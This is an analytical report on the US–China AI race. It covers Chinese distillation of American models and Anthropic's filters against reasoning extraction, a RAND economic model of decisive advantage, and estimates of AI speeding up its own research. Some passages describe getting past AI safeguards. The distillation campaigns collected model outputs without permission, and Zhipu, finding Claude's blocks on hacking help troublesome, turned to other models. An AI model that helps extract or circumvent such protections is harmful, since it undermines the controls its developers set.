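The agencies estimated that the companies obtained "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges". At Lambert's assumed 10,000 tokens per exchange, Anthropic's 190 million exchanges would come to 1.9 trillion tokens. Either typical exchanges are much shorter than he assumed or the agencies gave a very loose minimum, so any precise figure for how much text the companies obtained is unreliable.

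### The replies and the evidence

Beijing rejected the agencies' claims as "unfounded accusations" and said that many AI companies use distillation, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US*. Beijing also accused America of pursuing a monopoly. The newsletter AI Under Heaven reports that *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's theory magazine, had defended distillation in August as a legitimate technical practice that keeps AI development open. A memo from Fudan University in Shanghai argues that American policy is meant to keep AI access and competition aligned with America's interests.

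These replies defend the technique, which the Americans also use, but don't answer the charge that particular companies took particular data without permission. The accused companies seem to have said little themselves. Zhipu did not immediately respond when Reuters reported Anthropic's latest claims in October.

Nobody outside Anthropic has verified its counts. SCSP's *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report from a Washington think tank that wants stronger protection for American models, describes the earlier counts as allegations by the provider. Anthropic says it traced the requests through technical records, some of which matched the public profiles of Moonshot's senior staff, and that other companies saw some of the same activity. This evidence is fairly specific, and the agencies' statement gives it some support, but outsiders cannot examine the records.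 Anthropic also has an interest in the matter, because it supports export controls on chips and argues that distillation makes those controls look less effective than they are.

Outsiders can examine the Chinese models, which measurably resemble American ones and sometimes identify themselves as Claude or ChatGPT. One method compares the words that each model overuses. Its results suggest that DeepSeek switched from training on OpenAI's outputs to training on Google's. Ho is unsure how much weight to give these results, and has heard suggestions that Anthropic's models might have trained on DeepSeek's outputs. The internet is full of chatbot text, so a developer may train on some of it by accident. Tests that detect similarities between models don't measure how much a model gained by training on another's outputs.

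### How long the lag would be without distillation

*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) urges policymakers to find out how much distillation contributes before they restrict AI models further. The best-known estimate comes from Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft, who told the Hindustan Times that China's lag could almost double without distillation. The newspaper put the current lag at three to six months. The article gives no data or calculation to support Khan's estimate.

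A rough check is possible. If distillation reduces the compute a follower needs by some factor, the follower without it must wait until its own growth makes up the difference:

months added to the lag = 12 × log(saving) / log(yearly growth in effective compute)

With fourfold growth in compute and three- to sixfold algorithmic progress, effective compute grows 12 to 24 times a year.

| Saving from distillation | Months added at 12x growth | Months added at 24x growth |
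|---|---|---|
| 2x | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 3x | 5.3 | 4.1 |
| 5x | 7.8 | 6.1 |

If distillation cuts the compute followers need by a factor of three, losing it would lengthen their lag from between three and six months to between about seven and 11. So Khan's estimate is plausible if distillation saves as much as Ho thinks. But a smaller saving would also fit the observed lag. A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute should be about nine to 11 months behind without copying, while Epoch AI's average for Chinese models is seven months. A twofold saving would be enough to explain the difference.

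The calculation assumes that a follower without distillation would otherwise carry on as before. It would probably buy more data from human experts, do more reinforcement learning and study open-weight models, so the estimate of added months is more likely too high than too low.

The timing of Chinese progress fits poorly with the agencies' claim that distillation is the core of the strategy. According to SCSP's approximate readings from an Epoch AI chart, the gap between American and Chinese models fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 in January 2025. Most of that period came before the campaigns the agencies describe. The gap then grew to about 9 points by November 2025, while the campaigns were under way. Distillation could still have had a large effect, because companies may have distilled earlier without anyone noticing, and the gap might have grown faster without it.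 SCSP acknowledges real Chinese engineering gains and says benchmarks cannot separate them from the effects of distillation.

ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, offers a more direct comparison. In July 2026 its founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly told staff not to distil any model from outside the company and acknowledged that this was causing ByteDance to fall behind. AI Under Heaven adds that ByteDance had distilled OpenAI's products until 2023, when it banned the distillation of closed models. Zhang's admission is good evidence that distillation helps, since he had no obvious reason to exaggerate his company's difficulties. It doesn't show how many months the ban set ByteDance back, and ByteDance also differs from its rivals in money and chips.

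### The defences of autumn 2026

Anthropic said on 12 October that new safeguards had cut the reasoning data that distillers collected by 90% to 99%, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks*. The company had restricted how customers can reuse Claude's reasoning, added filters that block attempts to extract it, and banned tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI has also tightened its detection.

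Anthropic measured the reduction itself, on its own service. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* points out that it does not prove distillers have given up or aren't using other companies' models. Zhipu, for example, first tried to learn hacking from Claude Fable, found its safeguards too troublesome and turned to other models, according to Anthropic's September report. One company's defence may therefore do little for the American lead unless the others match it. Anthropic also admits that it doesn't know how long its measures will keep working, according to Clubic's *Anthropic pense avoir trouvé comment protéger Claude de ses copieurs*.

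Even a 99% cut may leave a useful amount of data. If Alibaba's 151 million exchanges averaged 10,000 tokens, 1% of them would contain about 15 billion tokens, nearly four times what DeepSeek used to train its students. That might be enough to copy a narrow skill, though probably not to keep up in every area. The companies still have whatever they collected before October.

The Hindustan Times reports that the defences might cost Anthropic 5% to 7% of its revenue, but most of that money probably didn't come from distillers. Sostav's *Anthropic могла заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude*, which cites the company's stock-market filing, puts the amount at $1.66 billion to $2.33 billion for January to September 2026. This covers everyone who broke the access rules, including unauthorised resellers and customers in countries where Anthropic does not offer Claude, such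 as Russia. At a hypothetical $10 per million tokens, 1.9 trillion tokens would have cost the five Chinese companies $19 million, or about 1% of the total.

The restrictions also cause problems for legitimate customers. Anthropic says its filters wrongly block fewer than one request in 1,000, but a company that sends a million requests a day could still lose several hundred of them. Since 24 September Anthropic has charged for some blocked requests, and several developers have had to rewrite software to fit the new restrictions.

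If the defences against distillation hold, the Chinese models of 2027 should provide the best test yet of how much distillation helps followers. But America tightened its rules on renting chips at about the same time, so the test will not isolate the effect of distillation.

### Whether imitation can produce a lead

Zhang reportedly justified ByteDance's ban by saying that distilling Claude would at best let the company keep closing the gap and would make it hard to "truly surpass" the leader. That wording is a paraphrase by the Chinese outlet LatePost, and The Information reported a different motive, that ByteDance wanted to avoid angering the White House. But others in China share the worry. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that China would "forever be a follower" unless it moved from imitation to originality. AI Under Heaven compares the situation to the Soviet Union's attempt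 to copy American microchips exactly, which kept Soviet engineers permanently behind.

Distillation trains a student model to produce what its teacher would have produced, so the student has no solution to copy when the teacher cannot solve a problem. A follower can get past this limit by keeping the teacher's best answer out of many attempts, combining several teachers with different strengths, and then using reinforcement learning to go beyond all of them. Ho thinks that catching up makes it easier to overtake later, because the follower starts its own research from a higher level. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, similarly warns that Chinese developers make lasting gains from each generation of American models they distil.

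A better argument for Zhang's position is that companies that copy neglect their own infrastructure. A former ByteDance researcher told AI Under Heaven that some laboratories distilled Claude instead of building their own infrastructure, "just to be fast". Researchers at Chinese laboratories suggest that recursive self-improvement may depend on sophisticated infrastructure, which distillers will not have. If so, distillers could lose more time later than they save now.

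Anthropic, however, alleges that Alibaba used Claude to build reinforcement-learning environments and study new model designs, and that Zhipu used it to improve its post-training. Companies that do this are using the leader's model to build the kind of infrastructure that the Chinese researchers expect distillers to lack. ByteDance can tolerate weaker models for a while because it has other income, but a start-up that stopped distilling might lose its customers before its own research produced results.

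## An economic model of when a head start lasts

A follower that copies a leader's AI model does not get the leader's income or data centres. In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a report for the American research institute RAND, Sytsma (2026) asks whether these could keep a country ahead even if its technology spreads. He defines a decisive economic advantage as one where economic feedback widens the gap between two economies until the follower can no longer restore the balance. This requires less than Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, because a country can be far richer than its rivals without being able to dominate them.

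Past leads have usually eroded. In a newsletter article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives Britain's early monopoly on machinery and America's dominance in semiconductors as examples. He uses his model to try to work out what would have to be different for a lead in AI to last.

### Three gaps that feed one another

The model has two economies, a leader and a follower, which differ in technology, deployment and hardware. Technology is how much each unit of labour produces, whether a person or an AI supplies it. Deployment is how much AI labour the economy uses. Hardware is the chips, data centres and power available to run the AI.

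Sytsma measures each gap as the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the two are level, 0.69 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has a hundred times as much. The gaps change each year as follows:

change in Δx = φ + λx Δx + β × (the smaller of Δz and Δh)

change in Δz = ξ + ρ Δx + λz Δz − τ × (the excess of Δz over Δh, if any)

change in Δh = ψ + μ Δy + λh Δh

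| Symbol | Meaning | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| Δx, Δz, Δh | Gaps in technology, deployment and hardware | |
| Δy | Gap in income per person | |
| φ, ξ, ψ | Extra yearly growth in the three gaps during the head start | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Effect of the technology gap on its own growth | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | The same for deployment | −0.36 to −0.09 |
| λh | The same for hardware | −0.37 to −0.10 |
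| β | How much a lead in deployment improves technology | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | How much a lead in technology increases deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | How much a lead in income adds to hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

The income gap depends on the other gaps and on capital, meaning ordinary buildings and machines:

Δy = α Δκ + (1 − α)(Δx + Δz)

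Here Δκ is the gap in capital per person and α is capital's share of income, which Sytsma sets at 0.3. When hardware is scarce, Δh replaces Δz, because an economy cannot use AI without the machines to run it. Sytsma simulates both fast and slow capital adjustment. With fast adjustment, investors respond at once to higher productivity, and the income gap equals Δx + Δz. With slow adjustment, only 70% of that gap appears at first, and the rest builds up over years.

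### When gaps close and when they grow

A negative λ shrinks a gap. If λx is −0.14 and nothing else affects the technology gap, it halves about every five years as the follower copies the leader. If λx is positive, the gap grows faster as it widens, which might happen if the leader used its better AI to make faster improvements to its AI.

The gaps can also grow when all three λs are negative, because they feed one another. With plenty of hardware, using AI more widely produces experience that improves the technology, and better technology leads to wider use. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. The gaps close only if copying and catching up are stronger than the loop, which requires

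λx + λz < 0 and λx λz > β ρ

When hardware is scarce, the loop runs through money instead. A richer leader buys more hardware, runs more AI, learns more from it and gets richer still. A shortage of chips can therefore protect the leader, as long as it can afford new ones faster than the follower can. The main condition for the gaps to close is now

λx (λh + μ) > β μ

Sytsma gives illustrative values for several imagined futures. The next table puts the values for three of them into the two conditions.

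| Imagined future | Ample hardware: λx λz against β ρ | Scarce hardware: λx(λh + μ) against β μ | Result over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI progress hits a wall | 0.063 > 0.005 | 0.06 > 0.0005 | The gap closes |
| Stable gap | 0.023 < 0.08 | 0.015 > 0.01 | The gap persists but stays limited |
| Development flywheel | 0.04 < 0.81 | 0.02 < 0.09 | The gap grows enormously |

In the second row, the flywheel would widen the gap if hardware were plentiful, but the shortage stops it. The third row is Sytsma's evidence that a decisive advantage does not require AI that improves itself. In this row, the technology gap would halve every three and a half years without the loop, but he sets β and ρ at 0.9, close to their maximum.

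If λx is positive, the gaps cannot close under either condition for any values in Sytsma's ranges, because the left-hand side is zero or negative and the right-hand side is positive.

### Where the numbers come from

Sytsma bases the range for λz on the spread of smartphones and the range for λh on the time it takes to build chip factories and data centres. The range for μ corresponds to spending between 0.3% and 10% of national income a year on AI infrastructure. He has no precedent for β and ρ, so he lets them take any value from 0 to 1.

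The upper limit of λx matters most. Sytsma starts with an estimate by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson (2025) that improvements in AI software have recently been worth a doubling of compute every six months, which is a growth rate of about 1.4 a year in logarithms. They think that automating AI research could make this three to six times faster. Sytsma uses a factor of four, so the extra growth is (4 − 1) × 1.4. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the economy's technology and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after others have copied what they can:

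0.25 × 0.5 × (4 − 1) × 1.4 ≈ 0.53

He rounds this to 0.5. Studies of where AI progress comes from give some support for the half, but the quarter is a guess. If only a tenth of the speed-up stayed with the leader, the limit would be about 0.21.

The calculation also assumes that only the leader has automated AI research. A follower four months behind might automate it four months later, but λx stays constant for all 20 years of a simulation. The calculation also gives a fixed amount by which the gap grows each year, while in the equation λx multiplies the gap. The two agree only when the leader's technology is already 2.7 times as good as the follower's.

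### What the simulations found

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, each with values drawn at random from the ranges. The leader's head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. He counted how many runs were heading back towards equality and how many reached a hundredfold gap in income within 20 years. If the two start with equal incomes, the leader has to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower to open a gap that large in 20 years.

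| Head start | Converging, fast capital | Converging, slow capital | Hundredfold gap, fast capital | Hundredfold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20.4% | 23.6% | 45.8% | 38.8% |
| 6 months | 20.2% | 22.2% | 52.8% | 44.8% |
| 12 months | 20.6% | 20.0% | 56.6% | 45.6% |
| 24 months | 21.6% | 20.2% | 62.0% | 58.4% |

The share of runs that converge hardly changes with the length of the head start. Each figure comes from about 500 runs, so chance alone could move it by three or four percentage points. The share that reach a hundredfold gap clearly rises with a longer head start, from 45.8% to 62.0% with fast capital.

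Of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, 96% had a positive λx. In nearly all the others, the gap depended on the leader spending its extra income on hardware, and in only two did it depend on the development flywheel alone. Sytsma explains that a leader that keeps using more AI usually runs short of hardware, after which money matters more than the flywheel.

In *Decisive Economic Advantage*, the median run with self-reinforcing technology took about ten years to reach an extreme, hundredfold gap, though a few runs took only three. Without such technology, the median was about 14.5 years. Bostrom and *AI 2027* describe much faster takeoffs, so the model is poor evidence about whether a sudden leap could decide the race within months.

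### What a longer head start changes

The figure stays at about 20% because the model's conditions for closing the gaps depend on λx, λz, λh, β, ρ and μ, but not on the size or length of the head start. A longer head start can make the gaps larger, but it can't change whether they eventually shrink or grow.

This is easiest to see in the technology gap alone. Suppose the head start adds 0.5 a year to the gap, the middle of Sytsma's range, and that only λx changes the gap afterwards.

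| λx | Head start | Leader's technology when it ends | 5 years later | 10 years later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.14 | 3 months | 1.13 times the follower's | 1.06 times | 1.03 times |
| −0.14 | 24 months | 2.7 times | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| +0.25 | 3 months | 1.13 times | 1.5 times | 4.6 times |
| +0.25 | 24 months | 2.7 times | 33 times | about 200,000 times |

In Sytsma's model, the length of a lead affects how severe the outcome is by a given date far more than it affects whether the lead grows or fades. Even the two-year head start fades when copying outweighs the leader's self-reinforcing advantage. If that advantage is stronger, even the three-month head start grows, and the two-year one puts the leader about eight years further along the same path.

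Sytsma's head start, however, is a period of extra growth for the leader, which is different from a lag. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), another model of a leader and a follower, distinguishes the two measures. Its follower starts six months behind, does its own research, and also closes a fixed share of the capability gap each month by learning from the leader.

Even when λx is positive, the follower can stay the same number of months behind. Like Kokotajlo's two cars, two economies on the same accelerating path could stay four months apart while the income gap grew. But a four-month lead would amount to a hundredfold gap only if the leader's output doubled about every 18 days. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) describes doubling times of weeks as plausible at the limits of technology, but economies have recently taken about 30 years to double.

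### How much the ranges decide

Sytsma drew λx evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it was positive in about five-eighths of the runs. Those runs had to diverge, because a positive λx always leads to divergence. The other values could affect the outcome only in the remaining three-eighths, and a little over half of those runs converged.

This also makes the 96% less informative than it sounds. About 2,500 of the 4,000 runs should have had a positive λx, and 1,942 of those (roughly 78%) reached a hundredfold gap. Only 82 of the other 1,500 or so (about 5%) did. A reader who disagrees with Sytsma's range can weight these two rates by a different probability of self-reinforcing technology. If that probability were 50%, about 42% of runs would reach a hundredfold gap, and if it were 10%, about 13% would.

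Even those figures are not real-world probabilities, because the ranges for β and ρ are guesses too. Sytsma says his results show what could happen under wide uncertainty and are not forecasts. But his claim that decisive dynamics "do not require exceptional assumptions" is too strong. Nearly all of the extreme runs require AI progress to keep feeding on itself for years, and whether it will is an open question that the model cannot be used to answer.

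A "divergent" run can still have a fairly small gap. About 28% of all runs were diverging but had not reached a hundredfold gap by year 20, and in these the leader's income was on average only about 1.3 times the follower's. A leader that started level with the follower would reach that ratio in 20 years by growing 1.3 percentage points a year faster. The gap would keep growing if conditions stayed the same, but they can change a great deal over 20 years.

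### Whether the follower can stop it

Sytsma restarted the runs that had reached a hundredfold gap from the point when the leader's income was five times the follower's, and let the follower respond. In "full-stack denial", the follower restricts the leader's access to advanced chips and supplies, which slows the leader's research and data centre construction. In "ecosystem containment", the follower tries to keep the leader's AI out of other countries' markets.

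| Response at a fivefold gap | Averted, with self-reinforcing technology | Averted, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Medium denial | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Strong denial | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19.3% |

"Averted" means only that the gap was still below a hundredfold in year 20. The right-hand column also rests on just over 80 runs.

The difference between the columns depends on how Sytsma translated policies into numbers. Medium denial lowers λx by 0.04, and strong denial lowers it by 0.06. Strong denial therefore turns a positive λx negative only if it started below 0.06, which is true of 12% of the positive range, so it is unsurprising that it averted so few of these outcomes. A policy that cut λx by 0.3 would look much more effective, but nobody knows how large a cut a real policy could achieve.

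Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. His results support this best where technology reinforces itself. There, strong denial averted about a quarter of those outcomes when it began early, and far fewer when it began late. Without self-reinforcement, strength seems to matter at least as much as timing. Strong denial averted three times as many outcomes as weak denial from the same starting point, and was only slightly less successful when the follower waited somewhat longer.

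A follower may also lack the means to restrict the leader's supplies. At present America, the leading country, restricts China's access to chips. China would need a comparable hold over America's supplies and would have to use it against an economy that was already five times as rich per person as its own.

### Labour, constant rates and politics

Sytsma assumes that AI can replace human workers in every task, so a country can raise its output as far as its AI labour allows. In an appendix he relaxes this assumption and finds that a decisive advantage is still possible, although its timing would change. He argues that once AI does most of the work, the remaining differences between people and AI hardly affect the result.

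That reply depends on AI being a reasonably good substitute for people, so it fails if some essential work needs people. Economists measure how well one kind of labour can replace another with the elasticity of substitution, which is infinite for perfect substitutes and below one when each kind is of little use without the other. With an elasticity of 0.5, Sytsma's formula implies that raising AI labour from 9 to 99 times human labour would increase effective labour by only 10%, whereas with perfect substitution it would increase tenfold. A leader held back by human bottlenecks would gain much less from deploying more AI, though it could still gain from better technology.

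The constant rates are harder to defend over 20 years. If λx never changes, the technology gap can reach 200,000-fold in a decade. Sytsma acknowledges that copying might speed up as the gap widens, because the follower has more to gain. He expects this would make divergence less common and leave a very large but finite gap instead of one that grows forever. When he changed individual values in his scenarios by 20%, the outcomes stayed almost entirely the same. This shows that the scenarios don't depend on exact values, but it doesn't test whether the rates would stay constant.

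The leader's own choices would also affect those rates. Forethought tentatively concludes that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world, but only with a concerted effort to stop its technology from spreading. That would mean stopping its own companies from selling AI abroad, where most of the world's factories and workers are. Other countries could also trade among themselves. America produces about a quarter of the world's output, so a bloc of all other countries would start out with an economy about three times as large as America's. Sytsma's model has only two economies, and they do not trade goods with each other.

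He also leaves out alliances, armies and governments that change their institutions under pressure. He answers that the model describes economic capacity, and that turning wealth into political or military power would depend on choices it does not cover. This is reasonable for a definition, but it weakens the claim that a follower cannot recover, because a government that saw its rival pulling away would have options besides trade policy. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* thinks even a small nation could outgrow everyone else with a head start of years, or "months maybe", if the others do not attack it or impose a very strong embargo.

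Other RAND researchers also warn of such reactions. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) caution that if countries expect the first to reach AGI to gain an overwhelming and lasting advantage, that belief could itself drive an all-out race. They want to make the AI industry more resilient in order to deter conflict without disrupting American progress. In Sytsma's median run with self-reinforcing technology, rivals would have about ten years to react before the gap reached a hundredfold.

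## Whether a lead grows when AI does AI research

In Sytsma's model, lasting divergence depends mostly on λx, which is positive if better technology makes further improvement faster. AI research might work this way. A laboratory whose models write code, run experiments and produce training data should finish its next model sooner, and that model should be better at research. The leader gets this help first. Whether its lead grows depends on how soon followers get the same help and how much of it they can afford to run.

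### A fourfold speed-up

In a hypothetical race, a leader is four months ahead of a follower, and both are improving at the same pace. The leader then builds an AI that makes its research four times as fast. The follower needs another four months to build one as good, and in that time the leader makes as much progress as it used to make in 16 months. If the original pace was 15 points a year on Epoch AI's index, the capability gap grows from 5 points to 20, the distance from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to GPT-5. But the lag is still four months, because the follower has just reached the level the leader reached four months ago.

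The outcome then depends on how much the follower speeds up. If its research also becomes four times as fast, it can cover those 16 months of progress in four months, so neither the gap nor the lag changes again. This is a numerical example of Kokotajlo's clock-time objection.

A follower with fewer chips would probably gain less, because it could run fewer automated researchers and fewer experiments. According to Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), human researchers questioned for *AI 2027* expected to progress about 40% more slowly with a tenth of their compute. That would turn a fourfold speed-up into a 2.4-fold one. The real penalty may be larger, since automated researchers need chips to run on as well as for their experiments. The table therefore assumes that research at a follower short of compute only doubles in speed. In the last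 two rows, the leader sells access to its AI from the first day, so the follower doesn't have to wait for its own.

| Follower's research | AI it uses | Gap after 16 months, in months of ordinary progress | Lag after 16 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four times as fast | Its own, from month 4 | 16 | 4 months |
| Twice as fast | Its own, from month 4 | 40 | 10 months |
| Four times as fast | The leader's, from the start | 4 | 1 month |
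| Twice as fast | The leader's, from the start | 36 | 9 months |

Access to the leader's AI cuts the lag from four months to one for a follower with plenty of chips, but only from ten to nine for a follower with few chips. The example also keeps each speed-up constant. If every new model sped up research further, the gap would keep growing even in the first row, although the lag would stay at four months.

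### Renting the leader's AI

Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss in METR's *Notes* whether feedback from AI research could sustain itself. Whitfill doubts that such feedback would secure America's lead. If OpenAI trains GPT-6, which trains GPT-7, which trains GPT-8, a follower could use GPT-8 to train GPT-9. The follower would then be ahead of OpenAI without paying for GPT-7 or GPT-8. Whitfill asks how OpenAI could prevent this, legally or technically.

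Followers may already be using AI to do AI research, if Anthropic is right that Alibaba used Claude to study new model designs. Public models are also getting better at this work, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues found in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

Whitfill's argument explains how a follower could stay close better than it explains how one could overtake. OpenAI would have GPT-8 before its customers did and would already be using it to build GPT-9. Even if GPT-8 helped the follower rediscover OpenAI's methods, the follower would still have to train a strong model of its own to build on. It could get ahead only if it had more chips or better ideas than OpenAI, or if OpenAI stopped making progress.

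The leader can also withhold its best model. In the fourfold example, each month of withholding adds three months of ordinary progress to the gap and about three weeks to the lag, assuming the follower has enough chips. After four months the follower has its own equally good AI, so withholding the leader's model for longer makes no difference. Anthropic held back Mythos for four months, which in this example would have been long enough to remove the whole benefit of access.

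A company that wants to earn money without helping its rivals could sell a weaker general model, a strong model that does only a narrow job, or finished products that its AI has designed. It could also limit how much each customer can use its models, since large-scale research takes a lot of computing.

None of these measures would help if someone stole the weights. They also work poorly if only one leading company adopts them. American companies are often just weeks apart, so a follower that could not get Anthropic's best model might rent one nearly as good from OpenAI.

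Even a follower with full access to the best models might fall behind because it lacks chips. Ho points out in his essay for Epoch AI that frontier companies can run more copies of the best AIs on their own research than their competitors. In April 2026 he thought the benefit was perhaps noticeable but not decisive, and he expected this to change within a few years. The capability gap could then widen even if the compute gap stayed the same. If he is right, export controls on chips would do more to preserve a lead than keeping models secret.

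### How fast research could become

The fourfold figure is hypothetical. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, ask how much AI could speed up its own development if the supply of chips stayed fixed. "Software" covers everything except the chips, including algorithms, data and training methods. Better AI does more and better research, but researchers find the easiest improvements first, so each further improvement takes more work.

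They compare growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of researchers to see which force is stronger. Their six-month doubling time for efficiency, which Sytsma also used, lies between estimates of eight months for training models and about four for running them. Efficiency has probably grown faster than the number of researchers, which in their model means the feedback would overcome the diminishing returns and progress would keep accelerating.

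The weakness in this comparison is that researchers also had more chips for experiments every year. Some of the progress that Eth and Davidson credit to extra people may have come from extra compute, which would not grow in their scenario. They acknowledge that a fixed supply of chips would limit experiments and that training each new generation could take months, but argue that better software also shortens experiments and training runs. That is plausible, but whether it is right matters a great deal for a short lead. If a run still takes three months, a leader four months ahead has time to train only one new generation before the follower reaches the point where the leader started.

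Forethought's later paper turns this into a simulation. It starts when a company has AI that can replace every human researcher with 30 equally capable AIs, each thinking 30 times as fast. That is 900 times as much research labour on the same chips. Three quantities largely determine the result:

- Software progress immediately becomes 2 to 32 times as fast as it was in 2020–2024, with a median of 8.
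- The returns to research, *r*, are between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. Progress accelerates further if *r* is above 1 and slows down if it is below 1.
- Software can improve by a factor of between 10⁶ and 10¹⁶ before it reaches its limits.

Forethought assumes that software had been doubling in effectiveness every three months, counting gains in both training and running models. After the initial speed-up,

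next doubling time = last doubling time × 2^(*p*(1/*r* − 1))

where *p* is lower if adding researchers in parallel brings less benefit. Forethought credits software with half of recent AI progress, so three years of overall progress from software alone requires 24 doublings. With an eightfold initial speed-up, *p* set at 0.3 and no limit to software, these doublings would take about six months if *r* were 1.2, nine months if it were 1, and 17 months if it were 0.8. If the initial speed-up were only twofold, each would take four times as long.

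The median eightfold speed-up in software progress makes overall AI progress four times as fast as usual, because half of AI progress ordinarily comes from extra compute, which the simulation holds fixed. The worked example therefore starts close to Forethought's central case.

| Ordinary progress | Chance of fitting it into a year | Chance of fitting it into four months |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years | About 60% | About 40% |
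| At least 10 years | About 20% | About 10% |

The last column matters most for a four-month lead. If the follower goes through the same acceleration four months later, the gap between them at any moment is the progress the leader made in the previous four months. By these figures, there is a 40% chance that the follower would at some point be at least three years of ordinary progress behind, or about 45 points on Epoch AI's index, while still only four months behind in time. These chances assume that the company already has the AI and never pauses for safety checks or legal review.

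### The guesses behind the percentages

The mathematics can make these chances look better founded than they are. One source for the estimate of the initial speed-up was a survey of just five researchers. When asked directly how much faster AI progress would become, they gave answers from 2x to 20x, with a geometric mean of 5x. When asked about separate sources of speed, such as fewer bugs and smaller experiments, they gave estimates that implied 14x, nearly three times that mean.

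The headline result depends heavily on this guess about the initial speed-up. Fitting three years of progress into one requires software to progress at six times its normal pace. Forethought draws the initial speed-up evenly on a logarithmic scale from 2 to 32, which gives it a 60% chance of exceeding six before any feedback begins. Feedback speeds up some runs and slows others, but the full simulation still gives 57%. Feedback matters more for the four-month figure, where the initial speed-up alone would give a chance of only about 21%.

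Forethought says that guesswork significantly influences its results, that the distance to the limits of software is especially uncertain, and that it does not put much faith in the specific numbers. It also cites Erdil and Barnett (2025), who doubt that the process would last beyond a tenfold improvement in algorithms. Forethought estimates that such an improvement equals about a year of ordinary progress. If the process stopped there, the leader would gain about a year, and the follower would make the same gain a few months later.

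The simulation is most useful for showing how the effect of a lead depends on assumptions about automation. A four-month lead should remain fairly small if full automation makes software progress only three times as fast and returns then fall, but not if it makes progress twenty times as fast.

### What Anthropic reported about itself

Anthropic has published more about AI's role in its research than about how that role affects its lead. In September 2026 it reported that Claude had "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Claude did this work under human supervision, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings behind these figures.

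The share of work that Claude leads also doesn't measure how much it speeds up research. If that 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, research would be only 1.35 times as fast. The actual speed-up could be larger because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller if the tasks it leads weren't holding up progress.

Anthropic also found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but warned that this almost certainly overstated the gain in productivity. Kwa (2026), of METR, argues that the figure still implies that coding agents alone more than doubled each researcher's output. His calculation uses standard economic models and assumes that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. That is a large assumption, because AI can easily produce long-winded code, and some of his colleagues disagree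 with his conclusion.

The largest figures are Anthropic employees' own estimates. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI, double what they had reported a few months earlier. The answers came from interviews and informal Slack polls, and METR considered the polls very weak evidence, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In May, METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

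Even if the staff were right about their own productivity, the company would not progress 12 times as fast, because they share a limited supply of chips. In Forethought's model, research input is labour to the power α times experiment compute to the power 1 − α. If α were 0.44, 12 times the labour on the same chips would roughly triple the pace of software progress. With compute growing as before, that would double the overall pace of AI progress.

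In its public risk report of August 2026, Anthropic estimated that AI had less than doubled the company's research speed. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a confidential version was less definite. Its central estimate was a speedup of just under twofold. Anthropic thought this was more likely too high than too low, but still considered a speedup of more than twofold plausible.

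METR read both versions and calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR also said that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far too small to matter to a follower, though it can matter for a company's safety rules.

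### METR's assessment

The best outside evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's staff spent 11 weeks at the company, saw test scores for unreleased models and data on training compute, and held about 15 interviews. They took no payment, though Anthropic gave them free use of its models.

They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. On Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

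That interval leaves out uncertainty about the method. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable analyses gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the estimate fell to 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR suggested that Anthropic's earlier figures might have been too low, or that its models might be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'. The index also favours tasks that are easy to check, and progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, either of which would make the recent acceleration look larger.

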